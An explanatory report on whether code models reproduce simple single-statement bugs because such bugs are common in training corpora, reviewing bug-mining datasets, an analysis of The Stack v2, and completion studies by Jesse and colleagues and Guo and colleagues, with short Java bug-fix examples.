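# Do code models reproduce simple bugs because the bugs are common? Corpus frequency, correctness and the choice of training data

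## What is a simple bug, and how does a code model learn to write code?

A code model is a language model trained on source code to write or complete programs. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor run on code models, which learn partly from code that programmers have published in open repositories. Some of the mistakes in that code are very small, such as a wrong variable name, two arguments in the wrong order, or a missing exclamation mark that reverses a condition. Code models sometimes make the same mistakes, occasionally matching a programmer's mistake character for character. They may do so because the mistakes are common in the training code, or because the models fail to work out which version of a line is correct.

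People who build coding assistants need to know why models reproduce simple bugs, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the models repeat what is common, developers can remove faulty code from the training data or train on it less often. Both take effort, and any rule that removes bad code also removes some good code. If the bugs have another cause, that effort is better spent on other remedies, such as testing the code the model writes.

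People who use the assistants worry instead that they will miss the mistake. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, point to user studies in which programmers relied too heavily on generated code and then struggled to debug it. They also cite Mosolygó and colleagues, who found that small bugs written by humans took a median of 4 days to fix when the person who made the mistake fixed it, and 136 days when somebody else did. Someone fixing an assistant's bug is always in the second situation, because they didn't write the bug themselves.

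### What counts as a simple bug

A simple bug is a fault that lies within one statement and whose fix matches one of a small set of edit templates. The definition comes from *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (Karampatsis and Sutton, 2019), which calls these faults "simple stupid bugs", or SStuBs, and lists 16 templates for Java. The templates include replacing one variable name with another, swapping two arguments of a function, changing a comparison operator, and adding a condition to an "if" statement.

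Karampatsis and Sutton wanted code that compiles both before and after the fix. A compiler translates source code into something a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A forgotten semicolon is therefore not a simple bug by their definition, because the compiler would find it at once. The word "stupid" refers to the fix. According to Jesse and colleagues, a developer can usually fix such a bug quickly after locating it, but locating it takes time.

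### One bug and its fix

JCommon is a free library of general-purpose Java code. One of its functions decides whether two outlines, called `p1` and `p2`, are equal. Each is a `GeneralPath`, Java's type for a shape drawn from lines and curves. The function first handles the easy cases, for instance when one of the paths is missing. It then needs an iterator for each path, meaning an object that steps through the segments of the outline one at a time. Until June 2008 the two lines that create the iterators were these:

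```java
PathIterator iterator1 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
PathIterator iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
```

The second line should have been:

```java
PathIterator iterator2 = p2.getPathIterator(null);
```

The faulty line compiles because `p1` and `p2` have the same type, and the compiler accepts either one regardless of which the programmer meant. The line also looks ordinary because it has the same shape as the line above it and calls a real method in the normal way. A reader skimming the function is likely to take the repetition as a sign that the code is correct.

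The bug makes the function compare `p1` with itself. Both iterators step through the same outline, every segment matches, and the function returns "true". Kolb (2008) explained in the original bug report, *JCommon 1.0.12 ShapeUtilities.equal(path1,path2)*, that any two existing paths counted as equal if they had the same winding rule, a setting that determines which regions of a shape are inside it. A triangle could therefore equal a star. David Gilbert, the library's author, replied three days later with a fix. When he reran the library's tests, they exposed a second bug, in the code that saves and reloads paths, which the faulty comparison had presumably been hiding.

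The change log in the corrected file, *ShapeUtilities.java* (Gilbert, 2008), dates the path comparison to February 2005, so the bug may have been in the library for more than three years. The comment above the function describes it as a test of two polygons, which is what the function before it does. Gilbert seems to have copied the comment from there and changed only part of it. The iterator line could have come about the same way, by copying the line above and changing one digit where two needed changing. Karampatsis and Sutton name copy-pasting as a likely source of this sort of error, and the bug fits two of their templates, one for a wrong variable name and one for calling a method on the wrong object.

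Researchers call the faulty statement, its replacement and the code before them a bug-fix pair. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) open *LLMs are Bug Replicators* with this example. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to complete the code, and it wrote `p1` again.

### How a model learns from a corpus

A corpus is the collection of code and text on which a developer trains a model. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the text used for Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens, including software code, and lists GitHub, the main public host for code, among the platforms that supplied datasets. Few companies publish their corpora. The Stack v2, an open collection of code in 619 programming languages, is an exception that matters for research on bugs. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 68 terabytes.

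A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token can be a short word, a piece of a longer word, a number or a punctuation mark. Software splits the text into tokens before the model processes it. Different programs split text differently, but one might split `p2.getPathIterator(null)` into `p`, `2`, `.get`, `Path`, `Iterator`, `(`, `null` and `)`. With this split, the JCommon bug and its fix differ in only one token, `1` or `2`.

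A code model learns by predicting the next token. Given a stretch of text from the corpus, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to slightly raise the probability of the token that does come next. The program repeats this process on other text until it has worked through trillions of tokens.

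Suppose the corpus holds an old copy of the JCommon file and a new one. Just after `iterator2 = p`, the training adjustment raises the probability of `1` in the old copy and of `2` in the new one. Both adjustments follow the same rule, which doesn't depend on whether the code works. The only sign in the text that one version replaced the other is a line in the change log at the top of the newer file, hundreds of lines away.

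Large language models learn by practising guessing the next word, whereas older n-gram models are built from counts, as Vassar's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025) explains. An n-gram model looks up the last few words in a table of how often each possible next word followed them. A large language model's training changes one shared set of parameters, so what it learns from one file affects its predictions in others. Many functions in the corpus compare a `first` with a `second` or an `a` with a `b`, and create one object for each. Training on those should favour `p2` in the JCommon function even if that file was not in the training data. Many other passages correctly repeat most of the preceding line, and training on those may favour `p1`. Most published code does roughly what its programmers intended, so a model that tracks what a function is for will predict the next token better. Next-token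 prediction can therefore teach a model something about correctness, even though it never measures correctness directly.

### How a model writes a line

The text that a user or program gives to a model is the prompt, and the text that the model adds is the completion. To test a model on the JCommon bug, a researcher would supply the file from its first line down to the line that creates `iterator1`, and let the model continue. Jesse and colleagues use this method. They request 64 tokens, which is enough for nearly all simple bugs (the median length is 25), and check whether the completion contains the known bug or the known fix. The prompt is the same for both, so it cannot bias the model towards either. It also leaves out everything below the missing line, including the loop that compares the two iterators.

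The model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding procedure picks one and adds it to the prompt. A poor choice therefore stays in place, and a model that has written `p1` continues from there.

Decoding can work in more than one way. Suppose that after `iterator2 = p` a model gives `1`, which is the bug, a probability of 0.6 and `2` a probability of 0.4. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines greedy decoding as always taking the most probable token, so it would always produce the bug. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would produce the bug in about six completions out of ten, even though the model is the same. The error rate that a study reports therefore depends partly on a decoding setting that has nothing to do with training.

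Sampling usually involves adjusting the probabilities. Al-Kaswan and colleagues draw five completions per prompt at a "temperature" of 0.8. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and at 0.8 the invented 0.6 would become about 0.62. They also set a "top-p" of 0.95, which restricts each draw to the smallest group of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability and so excludes the least likely ones.

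Researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to a given line without having it generate code. The probability of a line is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Such products quickly become tiny, so it is easier to add the logarithms of the probabilities. The sum, called the line's log-probability, is zero or negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the line is under the model.

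Longer lines tend to have lower log-probabilities because they have more tokens. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the negative log-probability over the tokens and exponentiating the result. If a model gives every token in a line a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely options at each step. A lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

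Text with a high probability under the model can still be wrong, and perplexity can hide the one token that matters because it averages over the whole line. In the invented example above, the probability of the faulty `1` is 1.5 times that of the correct `2`. If the line has ten tokens and the other nine are equally probable in both versions, the perplexity of the correct line is only about 4% higher than that of the faulty one.

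### What happens after pretraining

Pretraining is the long first phase of next-token prediction, and it produces a base model. Current coding assistants have been through several further stages. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a "midtraining" stage of hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly whole repositories, proposed changes, edit histories and build logs. Next comes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example tasks with good responses. One form of it, instruction tuning, teaches a model to answer requests as well as continue text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the better-rated behaviour more probable. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that practises in this stage with tools for searching a codebase,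 editing files and running commands. Its reward depends partly on whether the resulting code is correct, whereas pretraining has no reward for correctness.

### Two explanations for the same mistake

On the frequency explanation, a model writes `p1` because its training made `p1` the likeliest continuation at that point. Jesse and colleagues report that security researchers gave a similar explanation for the vulnerable code written by Codex, the OpenAI model behind the early Copilot. The researchers attributed it to Codex being a language model, which produces the likeliest continuation given its training samples. "Common" could mean that this exact line is frequent, that lines of this kind are frequent, or that the faulty version often follows code like the code in the prompt.

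The rival explanation is that the model fails to work out what is correct. The prompt contains the evidence for `p2`, since the function takes two paths to compare and `iterator1` already belongs to `p1`. A model that does not put these facts together may write `p1` even if no programmer ever made that mistake, perhaps because repeating the line above is usually correct.

If models reproduce simple bugs because the bugs are common, bugs with more copies in the corpus should appear more often in completions, and removing copies should make them rarer. If models reproduce them because they fail to work out the right answer, removing copies should change little, while a more capable model or a more informative prompt should help. Both explanations could also be true, with a model falling back on the common version only when it cannot tell which version is right. Removing faulty code would then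 help only on the lines where the model cannot tell.

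## How common are simple bugs in public code and in training corpora?

If code models reproduce simple bugs because the bugs are common, their training code should contain many of them. Counting them directly is impractical because someone would have to decide which of billions of lines are wrong. Researchers have instead searched the histories of public projects for fixes and checked one large open corpus for files that a programmer later corrected.

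### How Karampatsis and Sutton mined the fixes

Most programmers keep their code in a version-control system such as Git, which stores each saved set of changes, called a commit, with a short message from the programmer. A commit that fixes a bug therefore records both the faulty code and the fix. Karampatsis and Sutton built their dataset, ManySStuBs4J, by looking for such commits in popular Java projects on GitHub. They ranked projects by how many users had starred or copied them. The smaller version of the dataset covers the top 100 projects that use Maven, a tool for building Java programs, and the larger covers the top 1,000 Java projects.

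They kept every commit whose message contained at least one of ten keywords, including "bug", "fix", "issue" and "type". In the larger version this left 883,982 commits. They then discarded any commit that added or deleted a Java file, or that changed more than one statement at a single place, though a commit could still change single statements at several places. About 87,000 commits remained.

For every changed statement, the mining program built one syntax tree from the faulty code and another from the corrected code. A syntax tree represents code as nested parts, so a function call is a node with the function's name and each of its arguments beneath it. The program compared the two trees node by node until it reached the first difference. In the JCommon example, the first difference would be the object on which the code calls `getPathIterator`, `p1` in one tree and `p2` in the other.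 The program also dropped about 35,000 statements that had changed only because a programmer had renamed something.

It then compared each remaining pair of trees with the 16 templates. About a third of the 153,652 single-statement changes in the larger version matched at least one template.

### Five of the templates

The repository that holds the mining tool, mast-group's *SStuBs-mining*, gives an example patch for each template. The example for "wrong function name" comes from Gephi, a program for drawing networks:

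```java
if (graphModel.getGraph().getEdgeCount() > 0) {   // faulty
if (graphModel.getGraph().getNodeCount() > 0) {   // fixed
```

This condition should detect any non-empty graph. A graph can have nodes but no edges, so the faulty version treats some non-empty graphs as empty.

Another Gephi patch illustrates "change operand", where one of the two values in a calculation is wrong. The code centres a camera on the graph, and the line above the bug correctly uses the width to set the horizontal position. The next line sets the vertical position:

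```java
limits.getMinYoctree() + graphWidth / 2    // faulty
limits.getMinYoctree() + graphHeight / 2   // fixed
```

As in JCommon, the faulty line repeats a name from the line above where it needed a different one.

"Change unary operator" covers the missing exclamation mark, as in this example from Alluxio, a data storage system:

```java
&& BlockStoreContext.INSTANCE.hasLocalWorker()) {    // faulty
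&& !BlockStoreContext.INSTANCE.hasLocalWorker()) {   // fixed
```

A comment just above this condition states that the program should not cache a block when there is no local worker, but the faulty code does the opposite. A model completing this line would have that comment in its prompt, which is enough to determine the correct version.

In "same function swap args", the programmer passes the right values in the wrong order:

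```java
new NetAddress(resolvedHost, resolvedPort, -1)   // faulty
new NetAddress(resolvedHost, -1, resolvedPort)   // fixed
```

The last two arguments are port numbers for different purposes. Both are integers, so the compiler accepts either order.

The "more specific if" template adds a condition that the programmer had left out, as in this patch from Hazelcast, a system for sharing data between computers:

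```java
if (pairs != null) {                                  // faulty
if (pairs != null && pairs.getKeyValues() != null) {  // fixed
```

The loop that follows reads the key values and would fail if there were none. The programmer had checked whether one object was missing but overlooked that an object inside it could be missing too.

### Size and density

ManySStuBs4J is usually said to contain 10,231 simple bugs in its smaller version and 63,923 in its larger one. Both figures count a statement twice if it fits two templates. Karampatsis and Sutton report 8,438 and 51,433 without the double counting.

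They also estimated how common the bugs are, and other researchers often repeat their figure of one per 1,600 lines of code. The paper is inconsistent about which version that figure describes. Its introduction gives one per 1,600 lines for the smaller version and one per 2,500 for the larger, while its results section gives one per 2,400 for the smaller and one per 1,600 for the larger. The abstract's range of one per 1,600 to 2,500 lines is the safest to quote.

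Karampatsis and Sutton divided the number of simple bugs that programmers fixed over a project's whole history by the number of lines in its latest version, although most of those bugs were never in the code at the same time. When they divided by all the lines ever added or deleted, they got one bug per 20,000 to 30,000 lines. Both calculations miss bugs that nobody has noticed and those fixed as part of a larger change.

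### The same kinds of mistake in Python

Kamienski, Palechor and colleagues, in *PySStuBs*, applied a similar procedure to the 1,000 Python projects with the most stars on GitHub in January 2021. They found 73,013 simple bugs, including examples of 13 of the 16 Java templates. The other three templates concern features that Python lacks. The researchers added seven templates of their own, several of which arise from Python's loose handling of types. In the Ansible project, for instance, a programmer had passed `group` to a function that needed `group.id`. A Java compiler checks types, so it would normally reject that line.

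Richter and Wehrheim (2022), in *TSSB-3M*, searched more than 500,000 Python projects, deliberately including obscure ones, which might contain mistakes that a better-maintained project would catch early. One of their datasets holds over 9 million single-statement fixes. The stricter TSSB-3M dataset holds the 3.3 million whose commits changed nothing else, and about 1.5 million of those fit a template.

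The table gives the share of template matches that fall under some of the templates in each dataset.

| Template | Java, Karampatsis and Sutton (larger version) | Python, Kamienski and colleagues | Python, Richter and Wehrheim (TSSB-3M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable or other identifier | 35% | 12% | 16% |
| Wrong function name | 16% | 12% | 9% |
| Missing argument | 8% | 14% | 10% |
| Wrong operand | 1% | 6% | 12% |
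| Wrong modifier, such as "public" | 8% | none | none |
| Missing function call around an expression | none | 9% | 8% |
| Swapped arguments | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

In all three datasets, wrong identifiers rank at or near the top and swapped arguments are rare. The two Python datasets rank the templates similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. The percentages are less comparable between languages, partly because the Python researchers had more templates and assigned each bug to only one. Wrong operands make up twice as large a share of TSSB-3M as of PySStuBs. Richter and Wehrheim suggest that programmers find them hard to spot and so fix them later, in a separate commit.

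### How long the bugs last

The longer a bug survives, the more chances it has to enter a corpus and the more time other programmers have to copy it. Mosolygó and colleagues, whose results Jesse and colleagues summarise, found that simple bugs took around 240 days to fix on average. The person who wrote the bug fixed it in only 40% of cases, but those fixes were faster. They also found that simple bugs are more frequent where one developer has written a large block of code, which may mean that attention lapses during long stretches of work.

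Simple bugs vary widely in how long they last. In *How Effective is Continuous Integration in Indicating Single-Statement Bugs?*, Latendresse, Abdalkareem and colleagues (2021) traced 318 simple bugs in 14 Java projects. About 18% lasted less than a day, half lasted more than a month, and 11% lasted more than a year.

These lifetimes give a rough estimate of how many known bugs a single snapshot of the code contains. Suppose a project is ten years old, its simple bugs arrived at a steady rate, and each survived for 240 days. About one in fifteen of them would be present at any moment, so the rate of one bug per 1,600 lines would fall to roughly one per 24,000 in a snapshot. Even if there were ten undiscovered bugs for every known one, the snapshot would have about one bug per 2,200 lines. Public code therefore contains far more correct lines than faulty ones, and a model that learned the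 most common way to write each kind of line would usually write it correctly.

### Why tools rarely catch them

Static analysers are programs that look for likely bugs without running the code. Karampatsis and Sutton ran a popular one, SpotBugs, on their dataset and counted a bug as found if SpotBugs gave any warning about the faulty line. It found about 12% of the bugs. With every type of warning switched on, it also reported more than 200 million other possible bugs, so a developer would have to read a huge number of warnings to find one simple bug. The low detection rate is understandable, since `getEdgeCount` is a valid function and is the wrong one to call only because of what the surrounding code is meant to do.

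Latendresse and colleagues found no build failures caused by the simple bugs they studied, although running the code should work better in principle. They matched their 318 bugs to records from Travis CI, a continuous integration service. Many projects use such services to build the program and run its tests automatically when programmers submit changes. The bugs had entered the code in 240 commits, 176 of which had no build record. Of the other 64, five had failed builds. Another 18 builds failed just before the fixes. The researchers examined all 23 failures by hand. Where tests had failed, they had not run the faulty code.

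This finding applies only to bugs that reached a public repository. In a review with the same title as the paper, the website It Will Never Work in Theory (2022) suggested that developers may catch many small bugs by running tests on their own machines before they share the code. Bugs caught this way appear in neither the study nor a training corpus. The remaining bugs passed whatever checks the programmer made, and few of them will cause an obvious failure that would help a company filter them out.

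### Copied bugs and repeated slips

The same bug can appear in two projects because somebody copied the code or because two programmers made the same mistake independently. Copying raises a bug's verbatim frequency, the number of times the exact faulty code occurs in a corpus. Independent mistakes raise its pattern frequency, the number of times the same kind of code occurs with other names.

Copying is very common. GitHub users can fork a project, which duplicates it along with its history. When Richter and Wehrheim removed the duplicate commits that forks had brought in, their collection of single-line edits shrank from 66 million to about 33 million. When Jesse and colleagues prepared ManySStuBs4J for testing models, they had 34,595 usable entries, but only 16,899 after dropping those with the same preceding code, bug and fix. Statements that fit two templates would explain at most about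 12,500 of the 17,700 dropped entries, so at least 5,000 must have been real copies.

Programmers also repeat bugs within a single project. In *A large-scale study on human-cloned changes for automated program repair*, Madeiral and Durieux (2021) manually examined 3,049 patches from the smaller version of ManySStuBs4J, each of which changed the code in more than one place. In 68% of them, the programmer made the same or a very similar edit at least twice, usually within one file. One patch replaced `+=` with `=` in two copies of the line `s += s.length() + endString + s;`. Counting faulty statements would give two bugs there, although the programmer probably made one mistake and pasted it.

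After Richter and Wehrheim removed duplicate commits from forks, the template counts for TSSB-3M still included about 237,000 fixes to wrong identifiers. Programmers are unlikely to have copied all of those mistakes from one another, which suggests that they made some of them independently. A large corpus is therefore likely to contain many examples of each kind of simple bug, even if most individual bugs occur only a few times.

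None of these datasets shows a bug's conditional frequency, which is how often programmers write the faulty version in a given situation. The researchers collected only lines that somebody got wrong. To learn whether `p1` is a common mistake in functions like JCommon's, they would also have needed functions where the programmer wrote `p2` the first time.

### Fixes that did not fix a bug

All three datasets rely on keywords in commit messages, and a message can contain "fix" or "type" when there was no bug. Karampatsis and Sutton checked 100 random commits from the smaller version and judged the keyword method 94% accurate. They call the remaining noise almost negligible in the dataset's notes.

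That may be too generous, because they checked commits and the dataset consists of statements. If a programmer fixes a bug and tidies up an unrelated line in the same commit, the unrelated line enters the dataset as a bug. Some of mast-group's examples of the templates don't look like mistakes either. In one, a programmer made a helper function in a test "static", which lets other code call it without first creating an object. In another, a programmer changed a test of a messaging component to use five input-output threads instead of two. It is hard to see from the patches alone what was wrong with the earlier versions.

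Simple bugs are particularly hard to count in test code. Peruma and Newman (2021), in *On the Distribution of "Simple Stupid Bugs" in Unit Test Files*, found that about a fifth of the changed numbers in test files were in assertions, the statements that compare a result with its expected value. One programmer changed the expected size of a collection from 2 to 3. The 2 may have been a mistake, or the program may have changed so that 3 became correct.

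In the patches that Madeiral and Durieux examined, 47% of the "wrong function name" changes repeated another change in the same patch, compared with 11% for wrong identifiers. Someone who replaces the same function call throughout a file may be switching to a newer function rather than correcting a repeated error.

Richter and Wehrheim's stricter dataset avoids the mixed commits by including only commits that change one statement. This excludes about two thirds of the fixes in their broader collection. It still identifies fixes by the keyword, so pairs can be mislabelled. A model that writes the "faulty" half of a mislabelled pair has not made a mistake, so this noise affects any test that uses the pairs.

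### What is in The Stack v2

Public project histories show what a corpus might contain. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) examined an actual corpus, The Stack v2, to find out how many of its files were later corrected.

Git identifies each version of a file by a code computed from its contents, so identical files have the same code wherever they are. Jahanshahi and Mockus took the codes for all 583 million file versions in their copy of The Stack v2 and looked them up in World of Code, an archive of nearly all public version histories that holds about 45 times as many file versions. The archive records which version replaced which, and in what commit. They counted a file in the corpus as having a newer version if any commit in any project had replaced it. If the commit message contained a word such as "fix", "bug", "issue" or "patch", they counted the older version as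 buggy.

Searching across projects lets the method detect copies that missed a later fix. If someone copied the faulty JCommon file into another project and never changed it, that project's history would contain no sign of a bug, but the archive would link the identical file in JCommon to the commit that corrected it. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that about 15% of the file versions in The Stack v2 had appeared in more than one project.

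They analysed random samples of the full corpus and of a smaller version, which the corpus's makers had limited to 17 languages and cleared of near-duplicates.

| | Full corpus | Deduplicated version |
|---|---|---|
| File versions that have a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those that a fix replaced | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| File versions that a fix replaced, as a share of all | about 3% | about 1.5% |

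The last row is the product of the first two, about 17 million file versions in the full corpus and over a million in the deduplicated one.

These counts include files with any kind of fix, so they are weak evidence of how common simple bugs are. A fix may rewrite half a file, and if a commit fixes one file and makes harmless changes to nine others, the method would count those nine as buggy too. Keyword matching adds errors. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 of the commits and found three that were not clearly bug fixes, but 20 is too few to estimate the error rate reliably. The method also misses fixes whose messages contain none of the keywords.

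The method also cannot find bugs that nobody has corrected, and this may be its largest gap. About 58% of the file versions in the full corpus were first versions that no programmer in the archive had modified. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that much of this code has had little use, because code that people run often rarely works perfectly from the start. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this, and some short files may never have needed a change. If a file has no later versions, its history can't be used to judge whether it is correct. The 3% of files with a known fix could therefore be a small part of the faulty code in the corpus.

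Removing duplicate files reduces how often identical code appears, since a file that a thousand projects copied may then appear once. But the remaining copy may still contain the bug. The versions of a file before and after a one-statement fix are nearly identical, and measuring their similarity doesn't show which one works. A faulty function pasted into otherwise different files can also remain, because those files are not near-duplicates.

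Known security flaws are easier to identify than ordinary bugs because many have a number in a public catalogue called CVE. Jahanshahi and Mockus searched the whole deduplicated version for files that a later commit had replaced while citing a CVE number. They found 19,944 such files, linked to 6,947 different flaws. That is about one file in 4,400, but the count leaves out every security fix whose author did not cite the number. The median date of all the updates they found, including those unrelated to security, was June 2020, so many of the newer versions had been available for years when The Stack v2 came out in 2024.

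## Do code models reproduce known simple bugs?

Code models do reproduce known simple bugs, often exactly. Jesse and colleagues tested nine models on nearly 17,000 such bugs and found that six wrote the original bug about twice as often as its fix. Guo and colleagues used a different collection of Java faults and found buggy and correct completions about equally common. Both comparisons use only lines that a programmer had already got wrong, which makes them harder to interpret than they seem.

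### A test on 16,899 bugs

Jesse and colleagues took their bugs from the larger version of ManySStuBs4J, a collection that Karampatsis and Sutton mined from GitHub. They used Git to recover each file from just before and just after the fix, and dropped any entry whose fix came with other changes, because those changes could reveal the answer. For example, if a variable existed only in the faulty version of a file, including it in the prompt would steer a model towards the bug. After they also removed duplicates, 16,899 bug-fix pairs remained.

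Each model received the code before the faulty statement and continued it for up to 64 tokens. A program then searched the output for the known bug and the known fix, ignoring spaces and line breaks. The whole statement had to match, so a completion that differed from the fix only in a variable name counted as neither.

They tested two versions of Codex (Cushman and Davinci) and seven models from the open CodeGen and PolyCoder families. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the Codex models, so the sizes listed for them are estimates from earlier research. The bug-to-fix ratio in the last column is the number of completions that match the bug divided by the number that match the fix.

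| Model | Parameters | Bug | Fix | Neither | Bug-to-fix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Davinci | 175 billion | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 |
| Codex Cushman | 12 billion | 3,775 | 1,833 | 11,291 | 2.06 |
| CodeGen | 16 billion | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 |
| CodeGen | 6 billion | 4,168 | 2,944 | 9,787 | 1.42 |
| CodeGen | 2.7 billion | 4,102 | 2,756 | 10,041 | 1.49 |
| CodeGen | 350 million | 3,709 | 1,911 | 11,279 | 1.94 |
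| PolyCoder | 2.6 billion | 3,924 | 2,096 | 10,879 | 1.87 |
| PolyCoder | 400 million | 3,672 | 1,852 | 11,375 | 1.98 |
| PolyCoder | 160 million | 3,429 | 1,635 | 11,835 | 2.10 |

Davinci wrote the known bug for 26% of the prompts, the known fix for 13%, and something else for 60%. Programmers had fixed all of these bugs by February 2019, before OpenAI collected the training data for either Codex model, so the corrected lines were already public.

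CodeGen's ratio of bugs to fixes falls from 1.94 to 1.30 as the model grows, but only because it writes more fixes. The largest CodeGen model wrote 72% more fixes than the smallest, and also 16% more of the known bugs. A larger model predicts human code more accurately, including some of the mistakes on these lines.

Model size isn't the only influence on the ratio. Davinci is perhaps ten times as large as the largest CodeGen model, yet its ratio is about the same as the smallest CodeGen model's. Programming language does not obviously explain the difference, since both families learned mainly from Python and the test was in Java. Adding a single comment to the prompt lowered Davinci's ratio to 1.03, a larger change than any difference in size produced within a family.

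### Completions that match neither version

Exact matching can miss a bug or a fix that a model has written in another form. In one case, Codex wrote a number where the programmer had used a named constant with the same value. The line did the same thing as the fix, but the matching program counted it as neither the bug nor the fix.

To find out how often this happened, Jesse and colleagues read 401 randomly chosen non-matching completions from each family's largest model. They judged about 90% to be neither the bug nor the fix. They found 19 disguised fixes and 14 disguised bugs in Davinci's sample, and 28 disguised fixes and 10 disguised bugs in CodeGen's. If those shares hold for all the non-matching completions, Davinci's ratio drops from 1.96 to about 1.75 and CodeGen's from 1.30 to about 1.15. These corrections are rough because the samples contained few disguised matches and the three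 raters of Davinci's completions reached only fair agreement.

The other 90% are a larger gap in the evidence. The code above a line rarely determines exactly what must come next, so a completion that Jesse and colleagues describe as wrong may be reasonable. A programmer might log a message first, for example, or split the statement into two. Al-Kaswan and colleagues, who later repeated the test, make the same point about their own non-matching completions. The ratio for Davinci therefore covers only about 40% of its completions, and the rest may contain other bugs that no programmer ever made.

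### The repeated bugs had lasted longer

Jesse and colleagues also measured how long each original bug had survived, in commits from its introduction to its fix. The median was 265 commits where Codex repeated the bug, 106 where it wrote the fix, and 121 where it wrote neither.

They found that Codex tends to repeat the mistakes that took programmers longest to fix, and they take this as a warning that bugs from code models may also be slow to fix. That may be true, but the figures are for bugs that programmers fixed in their own projects, and no programmer in the study tried to fix one that Codex had written.

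There are at least two plausible reasons for this. A bug that lasts longer has more time to spread, so a corpus may contain more copies of it. Or some faulty lines may simply look right, so people reading the code miss them and the model completing it reproduces them. Only the first reason would support the frequency explanation. Measuring a bug's lifetime in commits also complicates the comparison, because a busy project can accumulate 265 commits in a few weeks, while a quiet one may need years. Busy projects are also likely to have more forks, so a high count may partly reflect a project's popularity.

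### Bugs and fixes in equal numbers

Guo and colleagues used Defects4J, a benchmark of real faults in open-source Java projects. Many of these faults are larger than a simple bug. The researchers kept the 546 faults whose fix modified existing lines and left out those whose fix only added or deleted code. They gave seven models the code above each faulty line and compared the first line of each completion with the faulty line and the corrected one.

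They also gave each model 546 ordinary lines, taken where possible from the same files and matched by type of statement, so a faulty "if" statement was paired with an ordinary "if" statement. This control separates difficulty with the faulty lines from difficulty with the project or the type of statement.

The table shows how they classified the completions. "Closer" means that the completion matched neither version exactly but resembled one more than the other.

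| Model | Exact fix | Exact bug | Closer to fix | Closer to bug | Unlike both | Exact match on ordinary lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 151 | 152 | 26 | 32 | 185 | 183 |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 91 | 101 | 87 | 142 | 248 |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 59 | 107 | 95 | 218 | 163 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 57 | 42 | 76 | 105 | 266 | 142 |
| Gemma 7B | 34 | 18 | 88 | 102 | 304 | 101 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 31 | 27 | 64 | 88 | 333 | 85 |
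| CodeGen 350M | 30 | 26 | 97 | 119 | 274 | 91 |

Guo and colleagues count a completion as correct if it matches the fix or is closer to the fix than to the bug, and as buggy if the reverse is true. On average, each model produced about 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones. When the researchers later had models vote on the best of several completions, about half of the classified results were still buggy.

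All seven models did worse on the faulty lines than on the ordinary ones. GPT-4 wrote the exact correct line for 12.27% of the faulty lines and 29.85% of the ordinary ones. Lines that programmers get wrong therefore seem to be harder for models too.

Guo and colleagues also report that 44.44% of the buggy completions were identical to the historical bug, though their counts, 415 out of 1,043, give about 40%. For GPT-4o the share was 82.61%, which they take as a sign that the model had memorised the bugs. But 85% of GPT-4o's correct completions were also identical to the historical fix, so when it came close to either version, it usually reproduced that version exactly. It also wrote either the buggy or the fixed version exactly for 55% of the faulty lines, compared with 34% exact matches for ordinary lines, which may mean that it had memorised this popular benchmark unusually well.

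The result changes when only exact matches are counted, as Jesse and colleagues did. The seven models wrote 495 exact fixes and 415 exact bugs, a ratio of 0.84 bugs per fix. Only GPT-4o wrote more bugs than fixes, by one. Both studies include a CodeGen model with 350 million parameters. Its ratio was 1.94 on ManySStuBs4J and 0.87 on Defects4J. The Defects4J ratio is based on just 56 matches, but a true ratio near 2 would rarely produce so few bugs. The ratio therefore depends heavily on which bugs a benchmark contains, as well as on the model.

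### Why text similarity is a weak test

The rest of Guo and colleagues' result depends on a similarity score between a completion and a known line, which is the average of two measures. The first is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both lines in the same order, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the longer line. The second takes the number of single-character edits needed to turn one line into the other, divides it by the same length, and subtracts the result from 1. Identical lines score 1. A completion that scores below 0.4 against both the bug and the fix counts as unlike both.

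In the JCommon example, the faulty and corrected lines are each 50 characters long and differ only in the `1` or `2` after `p`, so each scores 0.98 against the other. That character determines whether the program works, but it counts no more toward the score than a character in an arbitrary variable name.

A correct completion can therefore be scored as closer to the bug than to the fix. In the Alluxio example, the programmer had left out the exclamation mark before `BlockStoreContext.INSTANCE.hasLocalWorker()`. Suppose a model also leaves it out but adds `== false` after the call. The condition is then correct, because it is true exactly when there is no local worker. But the completion is nine edits from the faulty line and ten from the fixed line.

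The score can just as easily make the opposite error and count a wrong line as correct. In the Gephi example, the fix replaced `graphWidth` with `graphHeight` in a line that begins with `limits.getMinYoctree()`. If a model wrote `graphHeight` but started from `getMinXoctree()`, it would use a horizontal limit to set a vertical position. The line would still be close to the fix, so the score would count it as correct.

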